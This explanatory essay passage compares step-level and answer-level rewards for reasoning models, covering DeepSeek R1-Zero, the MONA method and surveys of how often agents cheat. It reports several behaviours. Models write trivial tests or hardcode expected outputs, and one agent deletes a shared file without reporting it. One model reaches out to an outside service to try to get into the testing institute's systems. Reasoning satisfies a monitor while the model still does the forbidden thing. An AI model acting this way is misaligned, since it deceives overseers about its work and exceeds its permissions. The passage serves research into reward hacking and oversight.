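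Safety measures often make a model perform worse, an effect called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues described the tax in their experiment as negative, because the method they considered safer also gave better answers. But they used the reward model only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, not to train that model. Training would have made any flaws in the scoring matter much more.

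### Why DeepSeek returned to rewarding answers

Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model, R1-Zero, without rewarding any reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked mathematical answers against known ones and ran the model's code on test cases. The researchers suspected that holding the model to human patterns of reasoning would prevent it from finding better ones.

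R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each problem. If solution i received reward rᵢ, training used its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Leaving format aside, suppose four solutions are right and score 1, while twelve are wrong and score 0. The right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and become more likely, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58 and become less likely. The same advantage applies to the whole solution, so a lucky mistake in a correct solution becomes more likely too. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the problem has nothing to teach.

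During training, the model's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Early in the project, the team had tried rewarding individual steps but stopped for three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a trained network as the judge also leads to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way the designer does not want. Retraining the judge to stop this takes more computing power and complicates training.

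The first two objections are specific to steps, but the third applies to any trained judge. On reasoning tasks, the DeepSeek team avoided neural reward models for both steps and answers. It did use them later to train R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to be helpful in ordinary conversation, where no program can check the answer. It used them only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

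Rewarding only answers also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. This reward brought back a little supervision of the process, though a program could calculate it without judging whether the reasoning was sound.

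Using a trained judge to score steps causes trouble because a high score for steps that look good is itself an outcome. The optimiser favours whatever the judge accepts, which may not be good reasoning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found in *MONA* that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a language model whose steps satisfy a monitor while it still does what the monitor was meant to prevent.

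### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It puts into practice the rule that later results must not affect the reward for a step. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action i to maximise the rewards from then until the end of the task,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

often giving later rewards less weight. MONA maximises only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ now stands for approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results. The model can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

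In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and another for the share of them that its code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but easy tests, sometimes all with the same expected output, and then code that did not solve the whole problem. Under MONA, it received less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

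For example, suppose correct tests earn 0.9 whether they are thorough or trivial, and the code passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Adding the pass rate gives thorough tests a total of 1.5 and trivial ones 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.9 alone, so it favours neither. The choice then depends on the model's earlier habits, as it does whenever designs tie on a score. An overseer who also checked for thoroughness would break the tie in favour of the thorough tests.

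In another experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the task when a block went in. By pushing one block in front of the camera, the agent could get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to do this, while an agent trained with MONA pushed in one block as intended. When the team made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even when the approval was very inaccurate, the team could find a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for blocking the camera.

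Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. After each action, they had a fixed model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The cheating came back. This supports the critic's view that the safety comes from keeping later results out of the reward, and that reading the steps is not enough.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also mislead the overseer about the value of a single action. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these cases are usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps, provided each step is small enough for an overseer to evaluate.

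The same restriction also reduces performance. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one of its winning moves first looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future models whose strategies people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. Their experiments were far simpler than the situations MONA is meant for, with only two steps in each language-model task.

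### How often do agents cheat today?

Single-step cheating is already common among agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks designed to detect cheating, some models wrote the expected test answers directly into their code. The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

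The table shows the share of runs in which each agent cheated. The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
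| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 a day, each as tempting as those in the test, a rate of 4.1 per cent would give a 57 per cent chance that it cheated at least once that day. A rate of 0.8 per cent would still give a 15 per cent chance.

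Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time, the next most honest model 39 per cent and Grok 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A low score on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about another, as it was for robot controllers.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, but that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. A setup mistake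 made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. AISI concluded that training methods strongly affect how much a model cheats, but warned that training the behaviour away may not be easy.

Cheating can spread from one kind of task to another. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model's rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent after it was trained to cheat on tasks where this did only minor harm. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But the result gives developers a reason to close even small, seemingly harmless loopholes in training tasks.

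*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that cross-prompt sharing, a change to the training algorithm, both suppresses and amplifies reward hacking in models trained on answers that a program can check. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had low cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, which shows that frequent cheating is avoidable, at least on those tasks. The results don't show whether step-level rewards helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

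### How far the comparison with robots holds

A reward for passing tests is underspecified, like a reward for ground speed. Selecting for speed produced tall creatures that fell over, and selecting for passed tests can produce a program that recognises the tests. The remedies are also similar, and include correcting the measure or varying the tests.

Rewarding a model only for steps an overseer recognises restricts it, much as a fixed trajectory restricts a racing drone. An overseer who approves any sensible step, rather than only those in one particular solution, gives the model more freedom, as the tunnel in MPCC++ did for the drone.

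The comparison fails because a chain of reasoning has no equivalent of the speedometer, which gives cruise control the size and direction of its error. A marker has to understand the problem to tell that step seven is wrong, and even then the verdict doesn't give the right step or measure how far away it is. Rewarding good steps therefore cannot provide the robustness that a simple feedback rule gives a machine.

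Models can check their own work, and R1-Zero learned to do so when only its answers were rewarded. As training went on, it stopped more often to reconsider earlier steps, and the word "wait" became much more common in its reasoning. But it relies on its own judgement to detect mistakes, so the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep it from noticing the mistake.

Programming is closer to physical control, because an agent can run its code and count the failed tests, somewhat as cruise control uses a speedometer. But cruise control can act only on the engine, so it can reduce the measured error only by changing the car's speed. An agent with permission to edit the test files can bring the count to zero without fixing the program.
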